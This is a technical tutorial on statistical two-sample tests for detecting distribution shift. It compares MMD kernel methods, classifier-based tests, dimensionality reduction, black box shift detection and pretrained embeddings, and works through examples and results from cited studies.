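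A test suited to a particular kind of change can still outperform the MMD when that change occurs. The KS test with the Bonferroni correction works best when at least one feature has changed a lot. If only one feature shifts, increasing the number of features from 100 to 3,072 multiplies the number of points the KS test needs by only about 1.4, compared with about 5 for the MMD. If the same total change is spread thinly over all the features, the MMD has the advantage because it adds up the small differences.

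With many features, the MMD detects other kinds of change less well than changes in the averages. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) studies the energy distance, which is an MMD with a kernel built from plain distances. It shows that as the number of features grows, the energy distance comes to detect only differences in the averages and in the variance summed over all features. This happens because nearly all pairs of points in high dimension are about equally far apart. Over such a narrow range of distances, the kernel is almost a linear function of the squared distance, whose average depends only on the features' averages and total variance. The same reasoning applies to a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth. The MMD could therefore detect a change in how two features relate in the camera example, which had only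 those two, but can almost lose this ability when they are among thousands.

For raw images with 3,072 values, the figures for independent features are too pessimistic, because the correlation between neighbouring pixels lowers the effective number of dimensions. But distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of what a picture shows. A photo of a fox and the same photo moved a few pixels to the left can be further apart than photos of two different animals. Liu and colleagues ran a Gaussian MMD test with an optimised bandwidth on images of 200 real handwritten digits and 200 generated by a neural network. The test detected the difference only 19% of the time. One remedy is to reduce the images to fewer, more meaningful numbers before the test, and another is to learn a better kernel.

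### Learning a kernel on held-out data

Liu and colleagues take the second route with what they call a deep kernel:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

In this formula, φ is a neural network that turns an image into a short list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw image. Two images count as similar if both kernels give them a high score. The small number ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if training φ goes wrong. Unlike a plain Gaussian kernel, a deep kernel can behave differently in different regions of the data, such as the differently stretched clusters in Blob.

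The procedure has four steps:

1. Split both samples into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, adjust the network and the bandwidths to maximise an estimate of J = MMD² / σ, where σ measures how much the MMD estimate varies from sample to sample when p and q differ.
3. Freeze the kernel.
4. Run an ordinary permutation test with this kernel on the test part.

The kernel is trained to maximise the ratio J because, for large samples, the kernel with the highest J has approximately the highest power. Maximising the MMD alone would not work as well, because multiplying a kernel by 10 also multiplies its MMD² by 10 without changing the test. In a comparison on four datasets, deep kernels trained to maximise J had an average power of 76%, compared with 65% for training on the MMD alone and 60% for training the network as a classifier that tells the samples apart.

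The split is necessary because a kernel trained to separate two samples will separate them even if p = q, by fitting chance differences between them. Testing on the training points would therefore produce far too many false rejections. The tester could instead retrain the kernel for every shuffle, but that would take hundreds of training runs.

On the handwritten digits, the deep kernel raised the power from 19% to 56% with 200 images per sample, and from 36% to nearly 100% with 400. The gain was much smaller on particle-physics data with only four features. With 3,000 points per sample, the deep kernel's power was 40%, against 38% for a Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth, and with 1,000 points the Gaussian kernel had slightly higher power. The deep kernel also had the highest rejection rate of the six tests compared on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected counterpart to a standard image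 test set.

The experimenters drew their test images separately from the training images. Someone with a fixed number of photos has to split them, so any photo used to train the kernel can't be used in the test. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta Two-Sample Testing* that when a small dataset is split, the training part is too small to find a good kernel and the test part is too small to benefit from one. They suggest learning kernels in advance from related pairs of datasets, which helps only if the new shift resembles the earlier ones.

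### Combining many bandwidths without a split

A tester who doesn't want to set aside data for choosing the bandwidth can try many bandwidths on the full samples, but has to correct for the repeated attempts. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, choose the kernel on the full data and then correct the threshold for the selection. According to Biggs and colleagues, the resulting test has low power in practice.

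*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced MMDAgg, which runs one MMD test for each bandwidth in a collection and rejects if any of them rejects at a stricter level u. The Bonferroni correction would make u needlessly strict, because tests with neighbouring bandwidths nearly always agree, so MMDAgg finds u from the data. One set of shuffles shows how each statistic varies when p = q. A second set shows how often at least one test would reject at a given u, and MMDAgg adjusts u until this happens 5% of the time. The experiments included up to 12,000 kernels without a loss of power. On images, MMDAgg performed almost as well as tests that use neural networks.

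They also prove that MMDAgg is almost optimal in a worst-case sense, without knowing in advance how smooth the difference between p and q is. The smallest difference it can reliably detect shrinks with the total number of points N at the rate

N^(−2s / (4s + K))

where s is the smoothness, and no test can achieve a better rate. The number of features appears in the exponent. For s = 1, halving the smallest detectable difference takes about 6 times as many points with one feature and 128 times as many with ten. Aggregation therefore solves the problem of choosing a bandwidth, but it can't remove the effect of dimension.

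MMD-FUSE, the test by Biggs and colleagues, merges the results for all kernels into a single statistic before any decision. It first divides the MMD² for each kernel by a measure of its scale, so that the values are comparable, and then takes a soft maximum. For r kernels with values v₁ to vᵣ this is

(1/t) log[(1/r) Σ exp(t vᵢ)]

The result is never above the largest value and at most log(r)/t below it, so one well-chosen kernel among many poor ones is enough to raise the statistic. Because there is only one statistic, a single round of shuffles gives the p-value, whereas MMDAgg needs a second round. In the paper's experiments, the test's power compared well with that of MMDAgg.

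Biggs and colleagues also show that a tester can train a neural network on all the data, without a split, provided the training ignores which sample each point came from. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them, meets this condition. As with the median heuristic, training on the pool is valid because shuffling leaves the pool unchanged. But such a network learns what is typical of the pooled images, which may not be what separates the two samples. The deep kernel of 2020 is trained to tell the two samples apart, so it needs the split.

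Both tests are still used as benchmarks. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) compares its own method with MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, and with single kernels whose bandwidths come from the median heuristic or a data split. It gives MMDAgg 1,999 shuffles in each of its two rounds and MMD-FUSE 1,999 in total, and notes that the computation is therefore unequal. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) develops a different MMD statistic and derives the distribution under p = q of a version that combines several kernels. That version uses bandwidths of one, two and four times the median distance, and combining them could raise the power significantly. The paper offers no theory for choosing those multiples and lists a more principled way to select and combine kernels as an open problem.

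## Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) trains a classifier to tell reference points from new points and checks whether it beats chance on held-out points. Like a test with a deep kernel, it uses one part of the data to learn where the samples differ and the other part to test that difference, but it needs only an ordinary classifier. The idea goes back to a 2003 paper by Jerome Friedman. Neuroscientists often use it to check whether a brain region responds differently in two situations. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) gives the example of a person hearing harsh or soft sounds.

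### From held-out accuracy to a p-value

For two samples of equal size, Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the test in five steps:

1. Label every reference point 0 and every new point 1. These labels record only which sample a point came from, not whether a photo shows a cat, a dog or a fox.
2. Shuffle the pooled points and split them into a training part and a test part, often of equal size.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the 0 or 1. Such a classifier is also known as a domain classifier.
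4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compute the probability of at least this many correct answers from pure guessing, and reject p = q if it is below the significance level.

If p = q, a photo contains no information about which sample it came from, so each answer has a 50% chance of being right. The number of correct answers then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 100 held-out photos, the test rejects at the 5% level if at least 59 answers are correct, since 59 gives a p-value of 0.044 and 58 gives 0.067. These p-values are valid even for a bad or overfitted classifier, because it wasn't trained on the held-out photos.

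The 50% benchmark fails when the samples differ in size. With 900 reference photos and 100 new ones, a classifier that always answers "reference" is right 90% of the time. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (Hediger, Michel and Näf, 2019) therefore computes the error rate separately for each sample and averages the two. If p = q, this average is 50% in the long run for any classifier.

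They also prove that the classifier's usual cut-off of 50% has to change. Suppose the share of foxes falls from 30% in the 900 reference photos to 20% in the 100 new ones. The probability that a photo is new is then 7% for a fox and 11% for any other animal. Both are below the cut-off, so even a perfect classifier assigns every photo to the reference sample, and the test has no power however many photos there are. Moving the cut-off to 10%, the share of new photos in the pool, solves the problem.

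### Power

The power depends on the number of held-out points, n, and on ε, the amount by which the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximation

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution curve of the standard normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 at the 5% level.

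Suppose the true accuracy is 55%, so ε = 0.05. With 100 held-out points, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.822 = −0.322 and the denominator is 0.497. The power is Φ(−0.65), or about 26%. With 500 points the numerator is 1.118 − 0.822 = 0.296, and the power rises to about 72%. The formula gives these values for other cases:

| True accuracy | 100 held-out points | 500 held-out points | 2,000 held-out points |
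|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| 55% | 26% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 64% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

The best possible accuracy can be as low as 55%. When the share of foxes falls from 30% to 20% and nothing else changes, the best rule assigns all foxes to the reference sample and all other animals to the new one. It is right for 30% of the reference photos and 80% of the new ones, which averages to 55% for samples of equal size. With 500 photos per sample, if half of all photos are used for training, 500 are left for the test, and the power is about 72% even if the classifier learns this rule perfectly. The test for two proportions had a power of about 95% with the same 1,000 photos, but its user has to know in advance to compare the share of foxes.

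The tester can raise ε by training on more points, but this leaves fewer for the test and so lowers n. Lopez-Paz and Oquab relate this trade-off to the choice of classifier. A flexible classifier can find complicated differences that a simple one misses, but it needs more training data.

### Lopez-Paz and Oquab's comparison with other tests

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried two classifiers, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each point to the sample most common among its neighbours. They first tested them on artificial data, using 100 trials per setting and the 5% significance level. One experiment compared a normal distribution with a Student's t-distribution, which has the same mean and variance but a sharper peak and heavier tails. The Kuiper test, a variant of the KS test, performed best, followed closely by the neural network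 and the mean embedding (ME) test, which compares the samples' mean embeddings at a few optimised locations.

In another experiment, one feature was a noisy cosine of the other, and the new sample contained the same values with the pairing shuffled, so only the dependence between the features differed. The neural network needed the fewest points to detect this, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was best at detecting it when the cosine oscillated quickly. These experiments included only the linear-time version of the MMD, which uses a small fraction of the pairs of points, so the MMD was a weak competitor.

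The experiments on real data also included the MMD with all pairs. They compared papers from different areas of the NIPS machine learning conference, and photos of positive facial expressions with photos of negative ones. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 1% level in 500 trials.

| Comparison | Test sample size | C2ST, neural network | MMD, all pairs | MMD, linear time | ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
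| Bayesian inference and deep learning | 216 | 100% | 90.6% | 26.2% | 95.4% |
| Bayesian inference and learning theory | 138 | 100% | 100% | 23.8% | 99.0% |
| Bayesian inference and neuroscience | 394 | 100% | 95.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Learning theory and deep learning | 149 | 100% | 87.6% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Learning theory and neuroscience | 146 | 100% | 100% | 53.8% | 96.0% |
| Positive and negative faces | 201 | 99.7% | 100% | 57.8% | 99.8% |
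| No shift, Bayesian inference | 215 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| No shift, faces | 201 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The C2ST had the highest or joint highest power on all the paper comparisons, with few false positives. The MMD with all pairs had about twice as many false positives as the 1% level allows, so its power is, if anything, slightly overstated. But most of these tasks were too easy to rank the stronger tests, since several detected nearly every difference. The figures for the competing tests also came from an earlier paper rather than a new run.

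### Scores instead of right and wrong answers

Accuracy gives the same weight to a photo that the classifier assigns with 51% confidence as to one it assigns with 99%. A tester can keep this information by comparing average scores:

T = average score of the new points − average score of the reference points

Accuracy is a special case of T. If the score is 1 for the answer "new" and 0 for "reference", T equals twice the amount by which the accuracy exceeds 50%.

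For other scores, the binomial distribution no longer applies, so the p-value comes from a permutation test. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues point out in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) that this takes little compute, since the tester can score each held-out point once and then shuffle the scores. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman prefer to shuffle all the data, including the training part, and train a new classifier each time. In their view, shuffling only the held-out points tests whether this classifier beats chance, while retraining tests whether any classifier can be learned that beats chance. They expect the difference in performance to be minor for large samples. Both methods control the false-positive rate, so the extra training is hard to justify after a split.

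Kübler and colleagues also derive which score is best. For large samples, the power depends on a signal-to-noise ratio R, the true value of T divided by a measure of its random variation. For samples of equal size, they show that any score, after the best possible shifting and rescaling, predicts the 0 and 1 labels with a mean squared error of

(1/4) / (1 + R²)

A useless score has R = 0 and an error of 1/4, the same as always answering 0.5. The smaller the error, the larger R, so minimising the squared error also maximises power. The best possible score is q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), the probability that the point x came from the new sample. The same probability minimises the more common log loss.

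This result lets the tester use automated machine learning (AutoML) for the training. AutoML software tries many types of model, tunes their settings and combines the best ones. Kübler and colleagues ran the AutoGluon package, with a default limit of five minutes, on the image shifts from the 2019 comparison by Rabanser and colleagues. That comparison had included a domain classifier of one fixed design. The table shows the average power over all the shifts.

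| Points per sample, before the split | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML classifier, probabilities | 38% | 61% | 67% | 87% |
| Same classifier, yes/no answers | 31% | 51% | 59% | 86% |
| Fixed classifier of 2019, yes/no answers | 11% | 42% | 51% | 67% |

Probabilities did better than yes/no answers at every sample size shown, although the advantage nearly vanished at 10,000 points. With 50 points and with 10,000, the choice of model mattered more than the choice between probabilities and yes/no answers. Knowledge about the data is still needed even with automation. If two samples of one feature are normally distributed and can differ only in their averages, Kübler and colleagues recommend the t-test.

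### What accuracy-based tests lose

Training a classifier to test p = q seems indirect, because finding a rule that separates two samples seems harder than deciding whether they differ. In *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing*, Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) calculated how much power this loses for normal distributions that differ only in their averages, with many features and a classifier that performs barely better than chance. They compared the accuracy of linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the samples, with Hotelling's test, the version of the t-test for several features.

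The power of both tests depends in the same way on the number of points, the number of features and the size of the shift. With samples of equal size, the accuracy test has a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.56, so it needs about 1.8 times as many points for the same power. A short calculation splits this factor in two. Using half of the data for training multiplies the number of points needed by √2, or 1.41, and replacing scores with yes/no answers multiplies it by √(π/2), or 1.25.

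Using a classifier loses so little because the test does not need a good one. According to the 2016 analysis by Ramdas and colleagues, the number of points needed to detect a shift of fixed size grows like the square root of the number of features, while the number needed to learn an accurate classifier grows in proportion to the number of features. A classifier slightly better than chance is enough if there are many held-out points. The factor of 1.8 applies only to this setting, and the loss can be larger or smaller with other classifiers and shifts.

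### A C2ST as an MMD with a learned kernel

Liu and colleagues show that the accuracy test is almost a special case of the MMD test. Let f(x) be a classifier's score, positive when it assigns x to the reference sample, and define a kernel that equals 1/4 if f(x) and f(y) are both positive and 0 otherwise. The mean embedding of a sample then depends only on the share of its points with a positive score, and

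MMD = |accuracy − 1/2|

For example, if the classifier assigns 60% of the reference photos and 50% of the new ones to the reference sample, its accuracy is (60% + 50%)/2 = 55%. The two shares differ by 0.10, and the MMD is half that, 0.05. With the kernel f(x)f(y), the MMD equals the difference between the average scores. The word "almost" is needed because classifiers are usually trained to minimise a classification loss, whereas Liu and colleagues choose their kernels to maximise power.

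They conclude that a C2ST restricts the kernel more than necessary. It learns one complete scoring function from the training part and can only apply it to the test part. A deep kernel test learns which features to compare, then uses the test points to determine how the samples differ in those features. In the comparison on four datasets, average power was 76% for the deep kernel, 55% for the accuracy test, 66% for the test using average scores, and 70% when the scores were trained for power. On CIFAR-10.1, the accuracy test rejected 45% of the time, the score test 53% and the deep kernel 74%. The dataset's creators had earlier tried what amounts to an accuracy-based C2ST, and it had not rejected.

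On the particle-physics data with 5,000 points per sample, however, the accuracy test had a power of 59% and the score test only 45%. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues averaged log-odds, which have no upper limit, so a few extreme points can dominate the average. Based on their theory, Kübler and colleagues recommend using probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. In their experiments, a single well-trained scoring function could outperform the deep kernel. AutoML did best on the Blob dataset, and a score learned with a kernel method did best on the particle-physics data. The equivalence shows that a C2ST uses a simple kernel, but it does not show that a more complicated kernel will always detect more.

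### The cost of splitting small samples

Like the deep kernel, a C2ST requires splitting the data, which can leave both parts too small if the dataset is small. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero, 2022) argues that C2STs are unsuitable for small datasets for this reason. Its alternative fits a two-dimensional grid to the pooled points without using the sample labels, assigns each point to its nearest grid cell, and compares the two samples' counts per cell with a chi-squared test.

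On one set of astronomical data, the grid test missed far fewer differences than the C2STs, even with small samples. On a second set, the grid test and a nearest-neighbour test that doesn't split the data improved as the samples grew, while both C2STs still missed most differences. One of those C2STs was a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the split is a plausible cause, although the two nearest-neighbour tests also differed in other ways. Using all the data did not always help. When two normal distributions with 1,000 features differed in their covariances, the grid test and the neural-network C2ST needed more points than the other tests.

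A tester can also use all the points by keeping the classifier and changing how it produces held-out predictions. Hediger and colleagues use a random forest, an average of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. Each point is classified using only the trees whose resamples left it out, about a third of the total, so every point serves for both training and testing. These "out-of-bag" predictions depend on one another, so the binomial test is not valid, and the tester has to shuffle the sample labels and grow a new forest for each shuffle. Hediger and colleagues report a substantial gain in power over the same test with a train-test split.

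In one of their examples, two samples of 300 points with five features differed only in the correlation between the last two features, which was 0 in one sample and 0.8 in the other. The test rejected with a p-value of 0.0099 (1/101), the smallest possible with 100 shuffles. Even so, they recommend random forests mainly for shifts in the distributions of single features, including cases where only a few features shift. They expect kernel tests such as the MMD to have more power for changes in the dependence between features.

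Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, average the classifier's log-odds over one sample. This approximates the likelihood ratio, the statistic of the most powerful test when p and q are known. They prove that their test approaches the same power if the estimated probabilities become accurate everywhere, a condition they call somewhat strong and artificial. In one experiment with 200 points per sample, one of 100 features changed from a normal to an exponential distribution with the same mean and variance. Their test had the highest power when it used a random forest, but it failed to detect the change when it used a support vector machine, as did the MMD. Cai and colleagues say they could always find a classifier with which their test beat the others, but a tester has to choose one before knowing which will work best.

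The objection to splitting the data is much weaker for large samples. An even split between training and testing is a convention, and Kübler and colleagues note that it is generally not optimal. For deep kernels, Liu and colleagues derive a training set size that grows roughly as N^(3/4), where N is the total number of points, so the share of data used for training shrinks as N increases.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the question

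A classifier can use anything that separates the samples. If the site stored the reference photos without compression and the new ones as JPEGs, the compression leaves faint edges between small blocks of pixels. A classifier can use these edges to reach an accuracy near 100% without using the animals. A table column with the row number or upload time has the same effect if the new rows come after the old ones. Rejection is correct because the stored data do have different distributions, but the tester may have wanted to know whether the animals differed.

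Lopez-Paz and Oquab encountered this problem when they used two-sample tests to judge image generators, comparing real photos of bedrooms and faces with generated ones on 10,000 held-out examples for each generator. On raw pixels, every test, including the MMD, separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. The problem is therefore not specific to C2STs, though a flexible classifier is especially good at finding such traces.

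A C2ST can help the tester look for the cause. The tester sorts the held-out points by the classifier's score and inspects both ends of the ranking, where the classifier most confidently assigns points to one sample or the other. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did this with generated images, and the ones the classifier most confidently labeled fake also looked worse. Kübler and colleagues removed the zeros from a set of handwritten digits and displayed the digits at both ends of the ranking to show how the samples differed. If the foxes have left, fox photos should dominate the reference end. If both ends show the same mix of animals, the classifier is probably using some other difference between the samples.

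The ranking shows which points matter to the classifier but not why, and people may miss compression marks even in the top-ranked photos. Accuracy close to 100% is also a warning sign when the expected change is modest. For example, if the only change is a drop in foxes from 30% to 20%, accuracy cannot exceed 55%. For tables, feature importance scores, such as those from a random forest, can directly show that the classifier is using a row number.

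Once the tester has found the trace, they can remove it from both samples, for example by saving all photos in the same format, and then train a new classifier and test it on fresh held-out points. Lopez-Paz and Oquab could not just delete the checkerboard pattern, so they passed all images through a neural network trained on natural photographs and ran the tests on its output. This let them rank the generators, although they concede that such a ranking is hard to check objectively.

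Bursts of near-identical photos, which already distort a permutation test, can also cause false positives when a burst is split between the training and test parts. The classifier can then recognise the scene and answer correctly even if p = q. Ranking the points would show many photos of the same few scenes at both ends. Putting each burst entirely in one part removes the classifier's advantage.

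## Reducing the data before testing

A small colour photo can have 3,072 pixel values. Using all of them can reduce the power of KS and MMD tests, and it gives a domain classifier more chance patterns to fit. Many testers therefore replace each photo with a shorter list of numbers before testing, which is called dimensionality reduction. This raises power if the list keeps the shift and drops irrelevant variation, but no test on the reduced data can detect a shift that the list leaves out.

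### What a difference in the reduced data proves

A reduction is a function f that turns a photo x into a shorter list f(x). If both samples come from the same distribution and f is fixed in advance, the reduced samples also share a distribution:

p(x) = q(x) ⟹ p(f(x)) = q(f(x))

So if the reduced data differ in distribution, the original photos do too. A test with a 5% false-positive rate on the reduced data therefore has the same rate as a test of the original photos. But the original photos can differ in distribution even when the reduced data don't, because f can give the same short list to different photos.

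For example, suppose four kinds of photo are equally common, with brightness 0, 10, 20 and 30 and sharpness 4, 6, 6 and 4. Then the lens slips out of focus, and every sharpness value falls by 3. The variance is 125 for brightness and 1 for sharpness, so a tester who keeps only brightness keeps 99% of the total variance. But the distribution of brightness has not changed, so a test on it rejects no more often than its false-positive rate, even with a million photos. A permutation test on sharpness could reject with four photos per sample, because the old and new values do not overlap.

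Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct, but speculate that they are "exceedingly unlikely" when nobody is trying to fool the test. Evidence from medical images, described below, suggests they are more common.

### Reductions that do not use labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the photos vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each photo is then reduced to its position along the first K directions. In the lens example, the first direction is brightness. Rabanser and colleagues keep 32 directions, which account for roughly 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten classes. PCA works well for shifts along directions in which photos vary a lot, such as overall brightness, but it can lose changes in fine detail.

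A sparse random projection is not fitted to the data. Each output number is the sum of a few randomly chosen pixel values with random plus and minus signs, multiplied by a constant. For photos with 3,072 pixel values, the usual version includes about 55 of them in each sum. The method roughly preserves distances between photos, although with 32 output numbers a squared distance is typically off by about a quarter. It does not favour any direction, so it can keep a change in a low-variance direction that PCA drops, but it mixes that change with the variation of other pixels. It can also miss very local changes, because a given pixel value has about a 56% chance of entering none of the 32 sums, and a fault in that value alone would then be undetectable.

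An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a photo into a short list of numbers, and a second part, which restores the photo from that list. The two parts train together to make the average squared pixel error small. The list therefore keeps what helps restore most of the pixels, and it may keep little information about a small fox in a large field. Rabanser and colleagues also try an untrained autoencoder, whose encoder has random weights and works like a random projection with some non-linear steps.

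### Using a label classifier

Black box shift detection (BBSD) uses the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the photos. For each photo, the classifier's softmax output is a list of probabilities, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The tester can run a KS test on each class's probability, with the Bonferroni correction, or keep only each photo's most probable class and run a chi-squared test on the class counts.

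Hard predictions discard the classifier's confidence. If the first probability is for "cat", a photo with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 both count as "cat", so a blur that lowers confidence without changing the top class shows only in the softmax outputs. Hard predictions and softmax outputs both keep mainly the information that separates the classes and lose much of what else is in the photo. Softmax outputs still gave the best results in the 2019 comparison.

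### Fitting the reduction on separate data

Any reduction that learns from data should learn from points that are not in the test. Suppose a label classifier gives its top class a probability above 0.99 for 90% of the photos it trained on, but for only 60% of other photos from the same distribution. If the tester reuses the training photos as the reference sample, the KS gap in the top probability is about 0.3, five times the threshold for 1,000 points per sample, so the test rejects even though p = q. PCA has a milder version of this problem because its directions partly fit chance variation in the sample it learned from, so new points vary less along them.

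Rabanser and colleagues avoid this by fitting each reduction on training data and then comparing separate validation and test sets. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) note in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, which introduced BBSD, that a classifier already in use and trained on older data uses up none of the tester's points. The tester can also fit a reduction on the pooled points without using the sample labels, as Biggs and colleagues do with their autoencoder, provided the p-value comes from a permutation test.

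False positives can make a comparison of reductions useless. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) turned documents into weighted word counts and compressed these with latent semantic analysis, a method similar to PCA. The MMD test's average p-value was 0.00 even when no drift had been added. A fixed reduction cannot make two identical distributions differ, so either the samples really differed or the fitting or the p-values contained an error. The same test also rejected with 10% and 25% drift, but those rejections are not evidence of power because it gave the same result without added drift.

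### Why label shift shows in the predictions

Under label shift, the photos within each class look as they did before, so a fixed classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rates. Writing ŷ for the predicted class, Lipton and colleagues obtain

q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

The rates p(ŷ = i | y = j) form the confusion matrix. If this matrix is invertible, the predicted shares change if and only if the label shares do, because each set of predicted shares corresponds to exactly one set of label shares. The proof also requires the reference data to contain every class that occurs in the new data.

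Take a site with only cats (class 1) and dogs (class 2), and a classifier that predicts "cat" for 90% of the cats and 20% of the dogs. If half of the photos show cats, the predicted share of cats is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

If the true share rises to 70%, the predicted share becomes

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

The predicted share is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the true share, so the tester can also calculate the true share of 70% from the predicted share of 69%. When the true share changes by 20 percentage points, the predicted share changes by only 14, so a test on the predictions needs about twice as many photos as a test on the true labels.

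The classifier doesn't have to be accurate. One that predicts "cat" for 10% of the cats and 80% of the dogs is wrong for most photos, but the share of photos it labels "cat" also changes by 14 points. With a classifier that predicts "cat" for 55% of the cats and 45% of the dogs, that share changes by only 2 points, and the test needs roughly 100 times as many photos as a test on the labels.

If the classifier predicts "cat" for 60% of the cats and also for 60% of the dogs, the matrix is singular (it has no inverse). The predicted share of cats is then 60% whatever the true share is, so no number of photos will reveal the shift. With more classes, a singular matrix may hide only some shifts. For example, a classifier that recognises foxes but treats cats and dogs alike can reveal a drop in the share of foxes, but not that cats have replaced dogs.

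The matrix can also be singular because a rare class is never the top prediction. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the softmax outputs instead. If the average fox probability is 5% for foxes and 1% for other animals, the average over all animals will still fall when the foxes leave. They also suggest comparing candidate classifiers by the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero when the matrix is singular. This comparison requires labelled reference data but no new data.

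They tested BBSD on handwritten digits by removing a fraction of the 5s from the reference sample. Without a shift, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. With half of the 5s removed, BBSD had more power than a kernel test on the raw images and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels. Its power also rose as the classifier was trained further.

### What BBSD misses outside label shift

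The guarantee depends on the assumption that photos within each class still look the same. A new camera can change the classifier's error rates, with the following results in the two-class example:

| Situation | Cats predicted "cat" | Dogs predicted "cat" | True share of cats | Predicted share of cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 90% | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| More cats | 90% | 20% | 70% | 69% |
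| New camera, same animals | 90% | 48% | 50% | 69% |
| New camera and more cats | 70% | 20% | 70% | 55% |

The new camera alone produces the same predicted share as the label shift, so a rejection shows that the photos changed but not that the label shares did. When the camera and the mix of animals both change, their effects on the predicted share can cancel exactly. Softmax outputs might still differ in that case, but they don't have to.

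A shift that has little to do with the labels can also leave the outputs almost unchanged. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. They resampled real datasets to change the share of sick patients, women or images from each scanner, and repeated each test 200 times. They compared BBSD on softmax outputs with MMD tests on neural network features reduced to 32 principal components.

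BBSD was clearly better at detecting changes in the share of sick patients. Even with 1,000 test images, the feature-based tests detected fewer than half of these shifts on average. But when the share of women in the chest X-rays changed, BBSD detected the shift less than 5% of the time, no better than chance. With 250 mammography exams, BBSD detected 25% of the scanner shifts, while every feature-based test except the one with a randomly initialised network detected at least 80%.

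The experimenters created these shifts deliberately, but a hospital's patients or scanners can change in the same way. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore run BBSD and an MMD test together and apply the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. With 1,000 test images, the combination detected nearly every type of shift more than 80% of the time. Its false-positive rate was close to 5%, except on the mammograms, where the BBSD part rejected the null hypothesis somewhat too often.

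### Embeddings from pretrained models

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an image or a text, usually in one of its last layers. A tester who uses a pretrained network doesn't have to fit a reduction and can use all the data for the test.

The information an embedding keeps depends on how its network was trained. Roschewitz and colleagues compared networks trained to predict labels with self-supervised ones, which learn without labels, for example by matching two altered copies of the same image. In one set of chest X-rays, the share of women fell from 44% to 25%, and tests on embeddings from the label-trained networks missed the change even with large samples. With self-supervised embeddings, the MMD test detected changes in the share of women 85% of the time on average with 250 images, and 100% of the time with 1,000. This is probably because training on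 labels encourages a network to discard information it doesn't need to predict them. A self-supervised network trained on everyday photos sometimes did better than one trained on the same type of medical image.

Two general-purpose networks can also keep different information. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) compared DINOv2, which learned from images alone, with CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. DINOv2 mainly grouped dog photos by breed, while CLIP grouped them by the dogs' gestures. DINOv2 would therefore probably be better for detecting a change in the mix of breeds, and CLIP for detecting a change in gestures.

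The choice can even change which dataset appears closest to the target. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) measured the distance between edited images and the conditions they were meant to imitate, for six editing tools:

| Editing tool | Distance with CLIP | Distance with DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen | 53.7 | 85.4 |
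| Gemini | 57.8 | 105.9 |
| Flux | 99.9 | 144.5 |
| imgaug | 201.5 | 307.1 |
| albumentations | 299.6 | 379.3 |

OpenAI's images were closest with CLIP embeddings, and Qwen's were closest with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The order of the other four stayed the same. The two columns use different scales, so a distance of 50 is meaningless unless the embedding is named.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) observed similar variation in actual shift tests. They trained three networks on one collection of aerial photos and tested small batches from two others, using each network's last features before classification. The same test's detection rate varied with the network and the new collection. They counted detections only in shifted batches, so some of this variation could come from different false-positive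 rates.

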